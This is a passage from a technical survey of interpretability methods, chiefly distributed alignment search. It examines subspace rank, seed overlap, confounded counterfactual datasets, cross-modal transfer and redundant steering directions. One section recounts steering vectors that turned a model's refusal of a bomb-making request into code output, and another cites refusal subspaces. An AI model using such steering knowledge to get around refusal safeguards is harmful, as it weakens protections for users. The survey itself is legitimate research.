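A subspace with too few dimensions loses part of the effect, and the choice of subspace can also become arbitrary. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two training pairs. In the first pair, the states differ only along the first axis, and the output responds only to that axis. The same is true of the second axis in the second pair. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair.

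Swapping a single direction in the plane of the two axes, at an angle φ to the first axis, has an effect of cos²φ on one pair and sin²φ on the other, so the average is ½ at every angle. If the loss depends only on the average effect, every direction in the plane is equally good, and the one training returns depends on the seed. At rank 2, the best solution is the plane itself, which gives the full effect of 1, and all successful seeds return it. At rank 3, the plane combined with any third direction is a best solution.

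If the free choices are random, the expected overlap between two successful runs is therefore 0.5 at rank 1, 1 at rank 2 and about 0.67 at rank 3. The model is the same in all three cases. We can't tell whether the rank is too small or too large by comparing seeds at one rank.

A single direction loses much of the effect in a task with many possible answers. In indirect object identification, the model continues a sentence such as "While Jessica and Andrew were working at the store, Andrew gave a ring to" with the other person's name. With twenty possible names, one coordinate cannot represent the difference between every pair, and a single DAS direction at the readout moved the log odds by a median of only 0.15 to 0.23 times the effect of changing the whole input, depending on the model. At rank 16, DAS produced between 1.13 and 1.60 times that effect.

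Juan and colleagues found a milder loss in Gemma 4, where accuracy at rank 16 was less than 90% of the rank-32 accuracy in two of the four conditions.

### When the rank is too large

Dimensions beyond the rank that a task needs may have no effect on the output. For two-answer tasks at the readout, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, no subspace smaller than the whole state can have a larger average effect than the best single direction. Adding k − 1 directions orthogonal to both that direction and the one to which the output responds gives an equally good rank-k subspace. The added directions can be chosen from a space of D − 2 dimensions.

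The measurements agree with the proof. In the thirteen models to which the proof applies, raising the rank to between 2 and 64 changed the effect of cross-entropy DAS by a median factor of 0.97 to 1.01. The rank-64 subspaces contained 91% to 99% of the squared length of the top eigenvector, and their other columns added no effect. The evidence therefore identifies only one of the 64 directions.

Suppose that two runs of rank k share one direction d exactly, and that their other k − 1 directions are random. Those directions lie in the D − 1 dimensions at right angles to d. The expected sum of squared cosines between two random subspaces of rank k − 1 in that space is (k − 1)²/(D − 1). The shared direction adds 1, and dividing by k gives

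expected overlap = (1 + (k − 1)²/(D − 1)) / k.

For k = 8 and D = 768, the expected overlap is (1 + 49/767)/8, or about 0.13. An investigator could easily conclude from such a low overlap that the two runs found different mechanisms, even if swapping d alone would produce the whole effect in both. At rank 64 in a model with D = 896, the expected overlap is 0.085, barely above the chance level of 0.071.

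If the runs share s directions instead of one, the same argument gives an expected overlap of (s + (k − s)²/(D − s))/k. With k = 22 and D = 3,840, ten shared directions and twelve random ones would produce an overlap of 0.46, about the value that Juan and colleagues found between addition and subtraction. Two subspaces with no shared direction would have about the same overlap if all 22 principal angles were near 47 degrees. The overlap alone therefore cannot distinguish runs that share some directions and fill the rest at random from runs whose subspaces are roughly similar throughout.

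Spare dimensions may not look random either. Training may leave a spare column close to where it started, so if all the runs start inside the same small span, their spare dimensions will overlap for that reason alone.

Fadnavis and colleagues raised the rank from 4 to 6 in Gemma 2 2B. Runs with five different seeds reached nearly the same loss, but the largest principal angle between two runs averaged 87.7 degrees, close to the 87.1 degrees for random subspaces. They conclude that the model uses four dimensions and that the two extra ones vary freely between seeds.

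The largest angle cannot support that conclusion. For two rank-6 subspaces, it would average about 89.4 degrees if they shared four directions and the other two were random, and about 89.7 degrees if all six were random. The value of 87.1 degrees is the angle whose squared cosine is 6/2,304, which is a typical angle between random subspaces rather than the largest of six. The overlap would have distinguished the two cases, because it would be about 0.67 with four shared directions and 0.003 with none.

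Another of their measurements does fit the idea of a core with spare dimensions. Deleting the learned subspace removed 19.1% of the hidden state's length at rank 2, 19.4% at rank 4 and 19.3% at rank 6, whereas deleting a random rank-4 subspace removed about 4%. The larger subspaces seem to have added directions in which the hidden states have only small components. This suggests that the runs share at least one direction in which the state has a large component, though confirming this would require comparing the subspaces themselves.

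### Finding the part that recurs

Training a solution at a lower rank and computing its overlap with two larger ones can show what the larger ones have in common. In the rank-8 example, d has an overlap of 1 with each of the larger subspaces, which have an overlap of only 0.13 with each other. To first order, the best subspaces should be nested in this way, because the top k eigenvectors of M span the best subspace of rank k.

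The LoRA paper provides an early example by comparing ranks 8 and 64, although it studied updates to GPT-3's weights, not subspaces of the hidden state in a frozen model. The leading directions of the two updates had an overlap of more than 0.5, while the remaining directions had much less in common. Two rank-64 runs with different seeds also shared several leading directions, but two random matrices did not. The paper suggests that the other directions were mostly noise accumulated during training.

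The directions in a LoRA update can be ordered by their singular values, which measure their size, but a DAS projector copies all k directions in full and so gives them no order. An investigator can order them by computing the k-by-k matrix PᵀMP and rotating the basis to its eigenvectors. This sorts the directions by their approximate effect without changing the subspace, so two runs can be compared on their leading directions first.

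With several seeds, we can also find the shared directions without a second rank, by averaging the projectors of all the runs and computing the eigenvalues of the result. A direction that every run contains has an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction that only one of five runs contains has an eigenvalue near 0.2. Five rank-6 runs that shared four directions would give four eigenvalues of 1 and ten near 0.2. Swapping only the shared directions on held-out pairs would then test whether they account for the effect.

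Subspaces trained at different ranks are not always nested. Fadnavis and colleagues trained subspaces of ranks 2, 4, 8 and 12 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and deleting them lowered accuracy by 37, 44, 33 and 35 percentage points, respectively. The cosines between the rank-4 and rank-12 subspaces averaged 0.45, and no direction matched between any two ranks with a cosine above 0.95. A mean cosine of 0.45 implies an overlap of at least 0.20, which is 26 times the chance level, so the two subspaces are related, but the larger does not contain the smaller.

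One explanation is that several partly overlapping subspaces serve the same function. Another is that the higher-rank runs may not have trained well. Their lower scores make this plausible, because a rank-12 subspace could have included the whole rank-4 solution and would then be expected to do about as much damage. Running several seeds at each rank would help to distinguish these explanations, because the overlap between ranks could then be compared with the overlap between seeds at the same rank.

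Not every large subspace contains a much smaller one that produces most of its effect. Juan and colleagues sorted the directions in their subspaces by how well they matched the directions along which number states trace circles, such as a circle that repeats every ten numbers. In a rank-16 subspace of Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 best-matching directions recovered about 84% of the full effect, and the other five did little by themselves. In Gemma 4's rank-22 subspace, the 11 best-matching directions recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and the full effect appeared only when both halves were swapped together.

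The measure may exaggerate the difference, because a swap counts as a success only if the model writes the complete number, and half an edit may be too weak to change either digit. Sorting the dimensions by their effect, instead of by how well they match a circle, might also show that fewer are enough. Still, these results give no reason to think that most of Gemma 4's 22 dimensions are unnecessary.

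### How investigators settle the rank

Arora and colleagues fix the rank at one, which leaves no spare dimensions. This works well for a two-way distinction at the readout, where extra rank adds nothing. When there are more than two possible answers, a single direction can miss most of the effect and can depend on which answers are most common in the training pairs.

The 90% retention rule that Juan and colleagues use guards against a rank that is far too small, but it does not limit how many of the chosen dimensions are unnecessary. It also depends on the reference rank. Rank 32 was the reference in Gemma 4, but in Ministral it was the rank they chose, because it kept 91% and 93% of the rank-64 accuracy in the two conditions they compared.

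This choice affects later results. Setting aside the nine dimensions that the output layer uses leaves 13 in Gemma 4 and 23 in Ministral, simply because the total ranks were 22 and 32. So neither number measures how many dimensions the model uses to hold a result.

A plateau rule raises the rank until the effect stops growing. Fadnavis and colleagues use it to get an effective rank of four, although elsewhere in the paper they give a figure of about six. A plateau shows that more dimensions add little, but two subspaces on the plateau may still differ in all the directions that aren't needed for the effect. The position of the plateau can also depend on how well the optimiser handles larger ranks, as the falling scores in Qwen suggest.

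Boundless DAS, a 2023 variant, learns the rank together with the rotation. It replaces the fixed number of swapped coordinates with a soft boundary, which training moves and gradually sharpens. But cross-entropy alone does not penalize keeping a dimension that does no harm, so the final rank may depend on where the boundary started or on the strength of any penalty for size. The learned rank is also not necessarily small, as the search for the carry showed.

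The rank matters most when a study measures something inside the subspace. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) use DAS to study what happens when "not" is added to a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" They conclude that negation largely preserves information about the kind of answer required, here a city, and mainly changes the part of the state that favours one candidate over another. A spare direction in either subspace would add to the change measured there even if it had no effect on the output. Showing that such a contrast does not depend on the rank would require repeating the measurement at several ranks or restricting it to the directions that recur across seeds.

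## What changes with the training pairs

Runs that differ only in seed or rank share the same training pairs. Changing the pairs changes what DAS searches for, because they are its only information about the concept. *MIB* notes that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, if the source sentence in the name-completion task replaces one name with a random third name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

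### Two variables that change together

Suppose an investigator wants to find the direction for the subject's number, but every singular subject in the dataset is "The author" and every plural one is "The senators". The base "The author near the garden" takes "is", and the source "The senators near the garden" takes "are". The edit might replace the subject's number, or it might replace the noun. Both hypotheses predict "are" for this pair, and for every other pair in the dataset they also predict the same target as each other. Any subspace therefore has the same loss and IIA under either hypothesis, so an IIA of 100% supports both equally.

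A small model shows what training would find. Let the hidden state hold number along a unit direction u, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the noun along a direction v at right angles to u, with −1 for "author" and +1 for "senator". Assume that later layers respond only to number, and that the model prefers "are" whenever the coordinate along u is positive. The source state minus the base state is then 2u + 2v. If DAS swaps a single direction at an angle θ from u towards v, the edited state has the coordinate

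−1 + 2(cos θ + sin θ) cos θ = cos 2θ + sin 2θ

along u. This is positive for every θ between −22.5° and 67.5°, so directions spread over 90 degrees all reach an IIA of 100%. If later layers also responded to the noun, and more strongly than to number, the noun direction alone would pass as well.

Cross-entropy does distinguish between these directions, but it is lowest at the wrong one, 22.5°, where the edited coordinate is largest. The coordinate there is 1.41, compared with 1 for the pure number direction. Every successful seed would return the same mixture, 22.5° away from the direction that later layers respond to.

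To separate the variables, the investigator can add "The senator" and "The authors". In a crossed pair, such as "The senator" to "The authors", number changes as before but the noun changes the other way, and the edited coordinate is cos 2θ − sin 2θ. Only angles between −22.5° and 22.5° now succeed on both kinds of pair. If the two kinds are equally common, the sine terms cancel on average and the pure number direction has the lowest loss. If only one pair in ten is crossed, the average effect still peaks about 19° from u.

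Pairs that change one variable at a time also help. Changing "The author" to "The authors" should change the verb, but changing it to "The senator" should not. Attribute isolation is based on adding pairs like the second, where the answer must stay the same. A dataset of regular plurals still confounds number with the final letter, as in "author" and "authors", but including irregular plurals such as "men" separates the two.

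### Separating an answer's position from its label

The multiple-choice task in *MIB* addresses the same problem. One prompt contains the statement that salmon meat is pink, a question about its colour, and the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink). The hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the correct option, here the fourth, and then retrieves the label at that position. Finding where the model represents the position requires pairs that distinguish it from the label, and the benchmark includes three kinds of source prompt for this purpose.

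| Change in the source prompt | Source's own answer | Expected output if the edit copies the position | Expected output if it copies the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| pink moves to third place | C | C | C |
| the labels become E, Z, F and L | L | D | L |
| both changes | F | C | F |

The first kind of pair cannot distinguish the two variables, because both hypotheses predict C. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) retrained DAS for the position at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B and scored each kind of pair separately. IIA was 100% when only the position changed, 89.5% when only the labels changed and 85.6% when both did. Two other training methods also scored 100% when only the position changed. A dataset with only those pairs would have given a perfect score without showing which variable the subspace held.

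On 44 pairs where the two hypotheses predict different letters, the DAS edit produced the letter expected from copying the position in 77.3% of cases. It produced the source's own letter in 5.3%, no more than the 6.8% without any edit. So the subspace seems to carry the position. Whole-state patching produced the position-based letter in 45.5% of cases and the source's own letter in 13.6%.

The average score needs a different baseline from the usual one because an edit that does nothing scores about 33% when the three kinds of pairs count equally. Such an edit succeeds on the pairs where only the labels change, since copying the position should leave the answer unchanged there.

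The benchmark discards prompts that the model gets wrong, which also weakens the design. Gemma 2 2B answers every prompt correctly when only the position has changed, but 70% when the letters are random and 74% when both have changed, leaving 50, 35 and 37 of the 50 test pairs of each kind. The smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B gets 100%, 52% and 60% right. The filter mostly removes the pairs that distinguish position from label, so a dataset can become more confounded than its designer intended.

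### Pairing, sources and labels

A counterfactual dataset supplies a pool of prompts, a pairing of sources with bases, and a target for each pair. Muratore and Mathis varied these separately to see how much each contributes. Their method trains a subspace for swapping, as DAS does, but takes its targets from the frozen model. The investigator lists the possible answers, which in this task are the four labels in the order of the options. Training moves the edited base run's probabilities for these answers towards the frozen model's probabilities on the source prompt, position by position.

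The comparison used the answer's position in Gemma 2 2B, again at layer 17, with three seeds per setting. Random pairing made little difference. When the targets were the model's own answers, shuffling which source went with which base lowered IIA from 89.94% to 89.87%. When the targets were the answers the hypothesis prescribes, shuffling lowered it from 91.40% to 90.06%. The test had 122 pairs, so even the larger drop amounts to fewer than two pairs.

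The choice of sources mattered more. Taking sources from the 108 prompts already used as bases, instead of from the benchmark's separate source prompts, lowered IIA to 84.24%. Drawing random pairs from all 383 prompts that the model answered correctly brought IIA back up to 90.84%, close to the 91.40% for curated pairs with prescribed answers.

This result should hold only when the pool of prompts is varied enough. Randomly pairing multiple-choice prompts that differ in position and label breaks most of the link between position and label. But doing the same with sentences about "The author" and "The senators" would not separate number from noun, because every pair that changes one also changes the other.

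The choice of targets matters most on questions the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis also trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma 2 2B answers 79.7% correctly. They used either the correct answers (gold labels) or the model's own answers as targets. They then checked, on 589 held-out pairs, whether the edited base run gave the model's own answer to the source question.

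| Training target | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement where the model gets the source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the model's probabilities for the four labels | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| the model's preferred label only | 92.9% | 79.3% |
| the gold label | 92.4% | 72.1% |
| no edit | 25.6% | 30.6% |

If the model's answer to the source question is C and the correct answer is B, the source state probably contains little that would produce B. Training on the gold label still gives a lower loss to subspaces that produce B, so the resulting subspace is partly fitted to the task rather than to the model. The last column uses only 111 pairs, and the gold-label result had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across seeds, compared with 1.0 for the model's own probabilities. Still, the gap of about 14 points is too large for one unusual seed to explain.

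The order reverses on the benchmark's score, which counts agreement with the correct counterfactual answer. The gold-label subspaces scored 71.45% and those trained on the model's probabilities scored 70.03%, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. Someone using only this score would slightly prefer the gold-label subspaces, even though they match the model less well.

These comparisons are all between scores. Muratore and Mathis do not report how much the subspaces trained on different pairings or targets overlap, and they caution that a subspace can pass the interchange test without being unique. The shuffled and curated pairs may have produced the same subspace, or different ones that work equally well.

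### A new sample from the same distribution

Two datasets can differ only because they are different samples of the same kind of pair. For example, two researchers might each draw 4,000 pairs from all possible two-digit sums. With unlimited data, both would have the same loss function, so any difference between the best subspaces for their samples is sampling noise. Repeating a run with different seeds but the same pairs does not measure this noise. The runs may agree closely because they all fit the same chance features of that sample.

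The bootstrap estimates sampling noise without collecting more data. Each resample contains as many examples as the original dataset, drawn at random with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others. Refitting the subspace on many resamples shows how much it depends on the particular examples.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, applied the bootstrap to subspaces associated with refusing several categories of request, such as harmful or copyright-infringing ones. For each category, they took the differences between hidden states for matched prompts that elicit or suppress refusal, removed two directions related to the overall decision to refuse, and kept the first two principal components of what remained, so these subspaces do not come from intervention training. They also used this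 method to obtain the overlaps between categories in the table below.

| Model | Overlap between resamples of one category | Overlap between different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces stable because random planes would have an overlap of only about 0.0005. The gap from random planes shows that the resamples have something in common, but not that they recover the same plane. Two planes that share one direction and are at right angles in the other have an overlap of 0.5, and the averages for Gemma and Mistral are below that. In Llama and Mistral, drawing new examples for one category changed the subspace about as much as switching to another category. This comparison is rough because the resampling figures are for one layer and the cross-category figures are averages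 over twelve.

A likely cause is that the principal components have similar variances. Sharma and colleagues report that the leading eigenvalues are not well separated, so a small change in the sample can replace the second component with the third. The same can happen in DAS when two directions have nearly equal effects, but these overlaps do not measure how often it does. An investigator could measure this by keeping the starting subspace and rank fixed, redrawing the training pairs, and comparing the resulting projectors.

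If sampling noise causes the disagreement, the angle between the subspaces from two runs should shrink as the number of pairs grows. Once the angle is small, it should roughly halve each time the number of pairs quadruples. Disagreement that persists with more pairs still would not suggest that the model has two representations, because both samples contain the same kind of input.

### A different distribution

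When the two datasets contain different kinds of pairs, the best subspaces can differ even with unlimited data. More sentences about "The author" and "The senators" would make the estimate of the mixture more precise but not move it towards the number direction. Subspaces trained on different distributions may therefore disagree because the model handles the inputs differently, or only because the pairs differ in what they vary.

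Muratore and Mathis found that the result can depend on whether the source or the base has the new labels. They trained subspaces on questions with capital letters as labels and tested them, without retraining, on questions labelled with digits. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the model chose the source's position on 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs, depending on how they had trained the subspace. When the base had digits, it did so on only 45.3% to 49.3%, even though it answers 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly. A random subspace gives about 32%. The subspace seems to hold the position in both kinds of question, but the model must also use something else to answer the ones with digits, which a test in only one direction would have missed.

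In their arithmetic experiments, Juan and colleagues changed the input from text to images. They took a subspace trained on text problems and used it to swap coordinates between two image runs, so no hidden state from a text run entered the computation. When the operation stayed the same, reusing a subspace across text and images recovered 53.2% of the native effect on average. Recovery differed greatly between directions of transfer and also varied between seeds.

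| Subspace trained on | Tested on | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text addition | image addition | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| text subtraction | image subtraction | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| image addition | text addition | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| image subtraction | text subtraction | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Each seed's figure is an average over three native subspaces. From text addition to image addition, the individual values range from about 0.25 to 0.36, depending mostly on which text subspace is reused. A single seed could therefore have made text and images look more or less alike than the average suggests. But the values differ by only about 0.1, and even the best seed falls more than 0.6 short of full recovery, so the choice of seed cannot explain most of the shortfall.

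### What the fitted rotation shows

Juan and colleagues then asked whether text and image subspaces have the same internal layout. They matched pairs of problems that appeared in both formats and recorded how the source state differed from the base state in the 22 coordinates of each subspace. From these they fitted a rotation Q and a single scale α that best turned the text differences into the image differences. On held-out problems, the edit to an image run was

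h_b + α P_image Q P_textᵀ Δ_text,

where h_b is the image base state and Δ_text is the difference between the corresponding text states. The reverse transfer works the same way. Averaged over the four same-operation transfers, this recovered 91.4% of the native effect. The rotation without the scale recovered 71.8%, and an unrestricted linear map recovered 96.3%.

The rise from 53.2% to 91.4% comes from switching to a different edit. Direct reuse changes the image state within the text subspace, while the fitted edit changes it within the image subspace, which already works on images. The fitted edit could reach 100% even if the two subspaces were at right angles, provided that the text differences predicted the image differences. Its score therefore measures how well one set of coordinates predicts the other, and is weak evidence about whether the subspaces coincide.

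The need for a rotation also doesn't show that the model has rotated anything, because two bases of the same subspace usually differ by a rotation. Scaling without a rotation recovered only 0.6%, as we would expect from two unrelated bases whether or not the subspaces were the same. A better control would treat the part of Δ_text inside the text subspace as a vector in the full hidden state, project it onto the image subspace and add it to the image run. This edit depends only on the two projectors. If it worked nearly as well as the fitted edit, most of the rotation would be a change of basis.

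The least-squares scale was about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 from images to text. The two numbers would be reciprocals if only lengths differed, but an imperfect match also shrinks a least-squares scale. Taking the square root of their ratio corrects for this and gives about 0.71. Swapping one number for another moves the hidden state about 70% as far in an image problem as in a text problem. This may be one reason image subspaces transfer better to text than text subspaces do to images.

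### Two representations, one, or a fit to the data

These results fit more than one explanation of how the model works. Direct reuse recovers between 30% and 69%, but we would expect almost nothing if the model handled text and image numbers entirely separately. Some sharing is unavoidable at layer 43 of 48, because the model is about to produce digits through the same output layer for every problem. Removing the nine dimensions that distinguish those digits cut IIA to below 1% in every condition, while removing nine random dimensions left it between 34% and 79%. The shared output could therefore explain much of the direct transfer.

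Juan and colleagues favour the view that the four conditions share a single representation in different coordinate systems. The strongest evidence is that the fitted maps can be chained. Going from text addition to image subtraction through an intermediate condition works almost as well as fitting that transfer directly. Over the four such transfers, average recovery is 79.9% with chained maps and 80.7% with direct ones. The model clearly arranges numbers in a similar way in all four conditions, but separate representations could also share an arrangement.

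The arrangement also appears outside the trained subspaces. After the digit-distinguishing directions were removed, the remaining coordinates in Gemma 4's trained subspaces could be used to identify an unseen number across conditions, from 20 candidates, 75.5% of the time. For random subspaces of the same size, with those directions also removed, the figure was 38.3%, and chance is 5%. In Ministral-3-14B, the figures were 93.35% for the trained subspaces and 72.3% for the random ones. Training finds subspaces with more of this structure, but we can't conclude from a similar layout that either subspace is the only place where the model represents numbers.

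The subspaces may also differ because each one fits its own data. The starting point and the gradient steps both depend on the training pairs, so a run trained on text is unlikely to include a direction along which only image states vary. The transfer would then be incomplete even if later layers responded to that direction in the same way for text and images.

Whether this counts as two representations depends on how "representation" is defined. If it means the set of directions along which hidden states vary with the number, the results suggest that text and images differ at least in part. If it means the set of directions to which later layers respond, direct reuse does not show whether they differ. Training on text and image pairs together would help to answer this. If a single rank-22 subspace matched both native scores, the two formats would not need separate subspaces, and the differences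 between the original subspaces would largely reflect their training data. If matching both scores required a higher rank, that would suggest that each format needs some directions of its own.

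## Many directions, layers and components with the same effect

Even when the seed, rank and training pairs stay the same, several edits may produce the same effect because there are several places to intervene in the model. A model is redundant for an effect if at least two different edits each produce it alone. A model can be redundant in three ways.

Many directions at one site may reach the same mechanism, because each has some component along a direction that later layers respond to. A signal may also pass through several layers, so that edits at layer 10 and layer 15 change the same computation at two points. Or the model may have separate parallel mechanisms, each of which is enough to change the answer. A second working subspace reveals a second mechanism only in this last case.

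| Type of redundancy | Relation between two working edits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | both have a component along one effective direction | remove that component from both edits; both should fail |
| Relayed signal | the earlier edit brings about the later change | make the earlier edit, then restore the later site to its unedited values; the effect should vanish |
| Parallel mechanisms | neither edit depends on the other | make one edit and hold the other site at its unedited values; the effect should remain |

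### More than 800 orthogonal vectors that write code

The most striking example of many directions with one effect comes from steering. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat is a small chat model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The vector came from an automatic search for one of that length with a large effect on the states at layer 16.

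Jacob G-W then trained more vectors to imitate the original vector. The program added each candidate at layer 8 while the model read a prompt, and used gradient descent to bring the layer-16 state, averaged over the tokens, closer to the average state that the original vector produced. After every step, it removed any component of the candidate along the original vector or the vectors already found. Because this step forced the vectors to be orthogonal, the finding was that the search kept producing vectors that imitated the original.

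It produced 1,558 vectors before the rest shrank to zero. Jacob G-W judged them mainly by reading the model's replies to a request for bomb-making instructions, which it would normally refuse. With a coding vector, the model instead wrote a program with a class called "Bomb". He also measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under each new vector and under the original, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

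The divergence stayed close to zero up to about the 700th vector and then became erratic. The answers were mostly code into the 800s, although the 893rd vector produced what looked like JavaScript and the 894th produced a refusal followed by pseudocode. By about the 1,032nd, most vectors produced refusals or ordinary answers without code. The figure of 800 is a judgement from reading samples, mostly on one prompt, not a success rate on a test set. Jacob G-W reports that the behaviour also appears on other prompts.

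The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to length 7, the model went back to refusing.

### Could they share a single direction?

One reply to the post suggested that all the vectors contain a little of one "true" coding direction d, plus a large part that does nothing. Orthogonality limits how much of d they can contain. If θ₁, …, θₙ are orthogonal unit vectors, the numbers dᵀθᵢ are coordinates of d in part of an orthonormal basis, so their squares sum to at most 1. If each is at least δ, then

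nδ² ≤ 1.

For n = 800, δ can be at most about 0.035, while a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022 with d. At length 20, a cosine of 0.035 gives a component of 0.7 along d, the same as the original vector of length 7 would have with a cosine of 0.1. The geometry therefore allows a single direction to explain the shared effect. If it does, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code, because they would have a component of at least 0.7 along d. This would be easy to check.

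When Jacob G-W added the average of the first 20 vectors, the model refused. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length a has length a/√n, so 20 vectors of length 20 have an average of length 4.5. Another reply pointed out that even single vectors fail at length 7. Multiplying the average by √n, which restores the original length, made the model write code again.

But if only the component along d mattered, the plain average should have worked too. Averaging shrinks the other components, which point in different directions, and leaves the component along d at its mean value of 0.7 or more. The plain average failed, which is evidence against a single direction with a linear effect.

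An effect that grows with the square of the added vector's length fits better. If the vectors do not interact, the plain average of n vectors has 1/n of one vector's effect, while the rescaled average has all of it. Shortening a vector from length 20 to 7 leaves 12% of its effect. The average of two vectors would keep half the effect, and with that average the model sometimes wrote code and sometimes refused. θ and −θ should also have the same effect, which can be tested. A quadratic effect also removes the limit on δ, since hundreds of orthogonal directions can each have a large one.

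Jacob G-W suggested that the model might store very common concepts redundantly, in several orthogonal directions. If so, rarer behaviours should have fewer vectors. The divergence plots seemed to support this, but after reading more of the outputs, Jacob G-W estimated that there were also about 800 vectors for answering as an alien species and for posing science problems. The similar counts suggest that the number depends more on the model or the search than on how common the concept is.

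The vectors may also push the hidden state to values that ordinary text never produces. They are long, which fits this explanation, but Jacob G-W did not penalize length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist. One could test the explanation directly by letting the model write code without steering and measuring whether its states vary along any of the 800 directions.

### Why this does not imply 800 DAS directions

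A steering vector can add any amount along any direction, but an interchange can add only the difference between the source and base states. To first order, the interchange effects of any set of orthogonal directions add up to no more than the sum of the positive eigenvalues of Tanyel and Ayvaz's matrix M. At the last hidden state in a two-answer task, M has at most one positive eigenvalue. In their movie-review example, the best direction had about three times the effect of whole-state patching, so at most about three orthogonal directions could each match the whole-state effect.

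Intermediate layers may have many more positive eigenvalues, and the first-order approximation may not hold for large edits. Still, the number of steering vectors that work at a site is weak evidence of how many DAS directions work there.

Learned steering vectors can differ even when training does not require them to be orthogonal. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors that teach a model what a codename such as "City 12345" stands for. Retraining the vector for one function with different seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the average state for the real concept minus the state for the codename, even though that candidate works well at early layers. A likely contributor is that a vector can include components with no detectable effect on behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath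 also found.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a direction, especially when there are only a few of them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports five vectors for traits such as autonomy and persistence, with no pairwise cosine above 0.086. Because the vectors had overlapping effects on behaviour, the paper concludes that the shared effect does not come from a single direction in the hidden state. But by the inequality above, five exactly orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the same direction. Removing the average of the five from each vector and steering again would be a better test.

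### Many inputs, one state eight layers later

A follow-up compared the effects of the 800 vectors at layer 16 on a new prompt, "How do I feed the cat?" The states produced by different coding vectors pointed in almost the same direction. They were less similar for the last vectors in the series, which also produced code less reliably. Random steering vectors gave states with low cosine similarity, so the shared prompt alone does not explain the result.

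Jacob G-W had trained the vectors to produce the same average state at layer 16, so some agreement was inevitable. The agreement on a new prompt is more informative, because it shows that the match extends beyond the training example. Layers 9 to 16 evidently turn many different changes into much the same change. This looks like one later mechanism that many different vectors can trigger, rather than 800 separate mechanisms for writing code.

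The number of solutions an investigator finds can therefore depend on the layer. A search at layer 8 could return hundreds of unrelated vectors, while a comparison at layer 16 would show a single effect.

### Why a working subspace changes from layer to layer

As in the earlier example, let the subject's number lie along a unit direction u (−1 for singular, +1 for plural). Now let the next layer copy this coordinate into a perpendicular direction v, so that both directions carry the same signal after that layer. A singular subject then has the state −u before the layer and −u − v after it. If all later layers respond only to v, swapping u works before the layer but not after it. Swapping v works after the layer but does nothing before it, because every input there has a coordinate of zero along v.

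More generally, a layer adds some function F of the state to the state itself. An edit e made before the layer therefore arrives after it as

e + F(h + e) − F(h) ≈ (I + J)e,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F at h. The edit stays inside its original subspace only if J maps that subspace into itself. J also varies with h, so the same edit can arrive in different directions on different inputs.

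*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that directions at different depths are comparable because the residual stream is additive. They are comparable in one respect, since they share a coordinate system and whatever one layer writes stays in place until another layer changes it. But a coordinate may not have the same meaning at both depths, because a later layer can cancel what earlier layers wrote along it, write something else along it, or stop responding to it.

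Random directions in that study's models typically have a cosine of 0.016 to 0.020, so a much higher cosine between layers is good evidence of a shared direction. A low cosine has several possible explanations. For example, in Gemma-3 12B, steering vectors from two sets of exam questions, GPQA and MMLU, pointed in similar directions, but a vector from a third set, BBH, did not. The BBH vector also came from an earlier layer, so either the questions or the depth could explain the difference.

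### Carrying an edit forward

A better way to compare edits trained at two different layers is to run the model on the same input with and without the earlier layer's edit, then subtract the unedited state at the later layer from the edited one. The difference is the shift that the earlier edit causes at the later layer, which can be compared with the shift made by an edit trained there.

This test has a causal version for DAS. The investigator makes the earlier edit, then restores the coordinates in the later subspace to their unedited values. If the effect disappears, the earlier edit works through the later subspace, regardless of how much the two subspaces overlap. In the example with u and v, the change of 2u arrives as 2u + 2v, and restoring the coordinate along v removes the effect.

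*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares the shifts produced by steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, one layer at a time. Steering at different layers gave similar performance. Vectors trained at all earlier layers produced average shifts at the final layer that had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, although the shifts formed two clusters, for layers 0–17 and layers 18–26. The vector trained at the final layer was the exception, with a cosine of about 0.21.

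At intermediate layers, however, a shift carried forward from an earlier layer was nearly orthogonal to the steering vector trained at the later layer, and the paper concludes that the layers rely on different learned mechanisms. That conclusion needs a baseline from two vectors trained at the same layer with different seeds. If those were also nearly orthogonal, as the codename experiment suggests they could be, the low cosines between layers would not be evidence of separate mechanisms.

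The agreement at the final layer is also weaker evidence than it appears, because edits that raise the probabilities of the same tokens must push the final state in similar ways, even if they work through different computations in earlier layers. It would be most informative to compare the shifts from two edits after they have propagated to a middle layer, before the model's output is determined.

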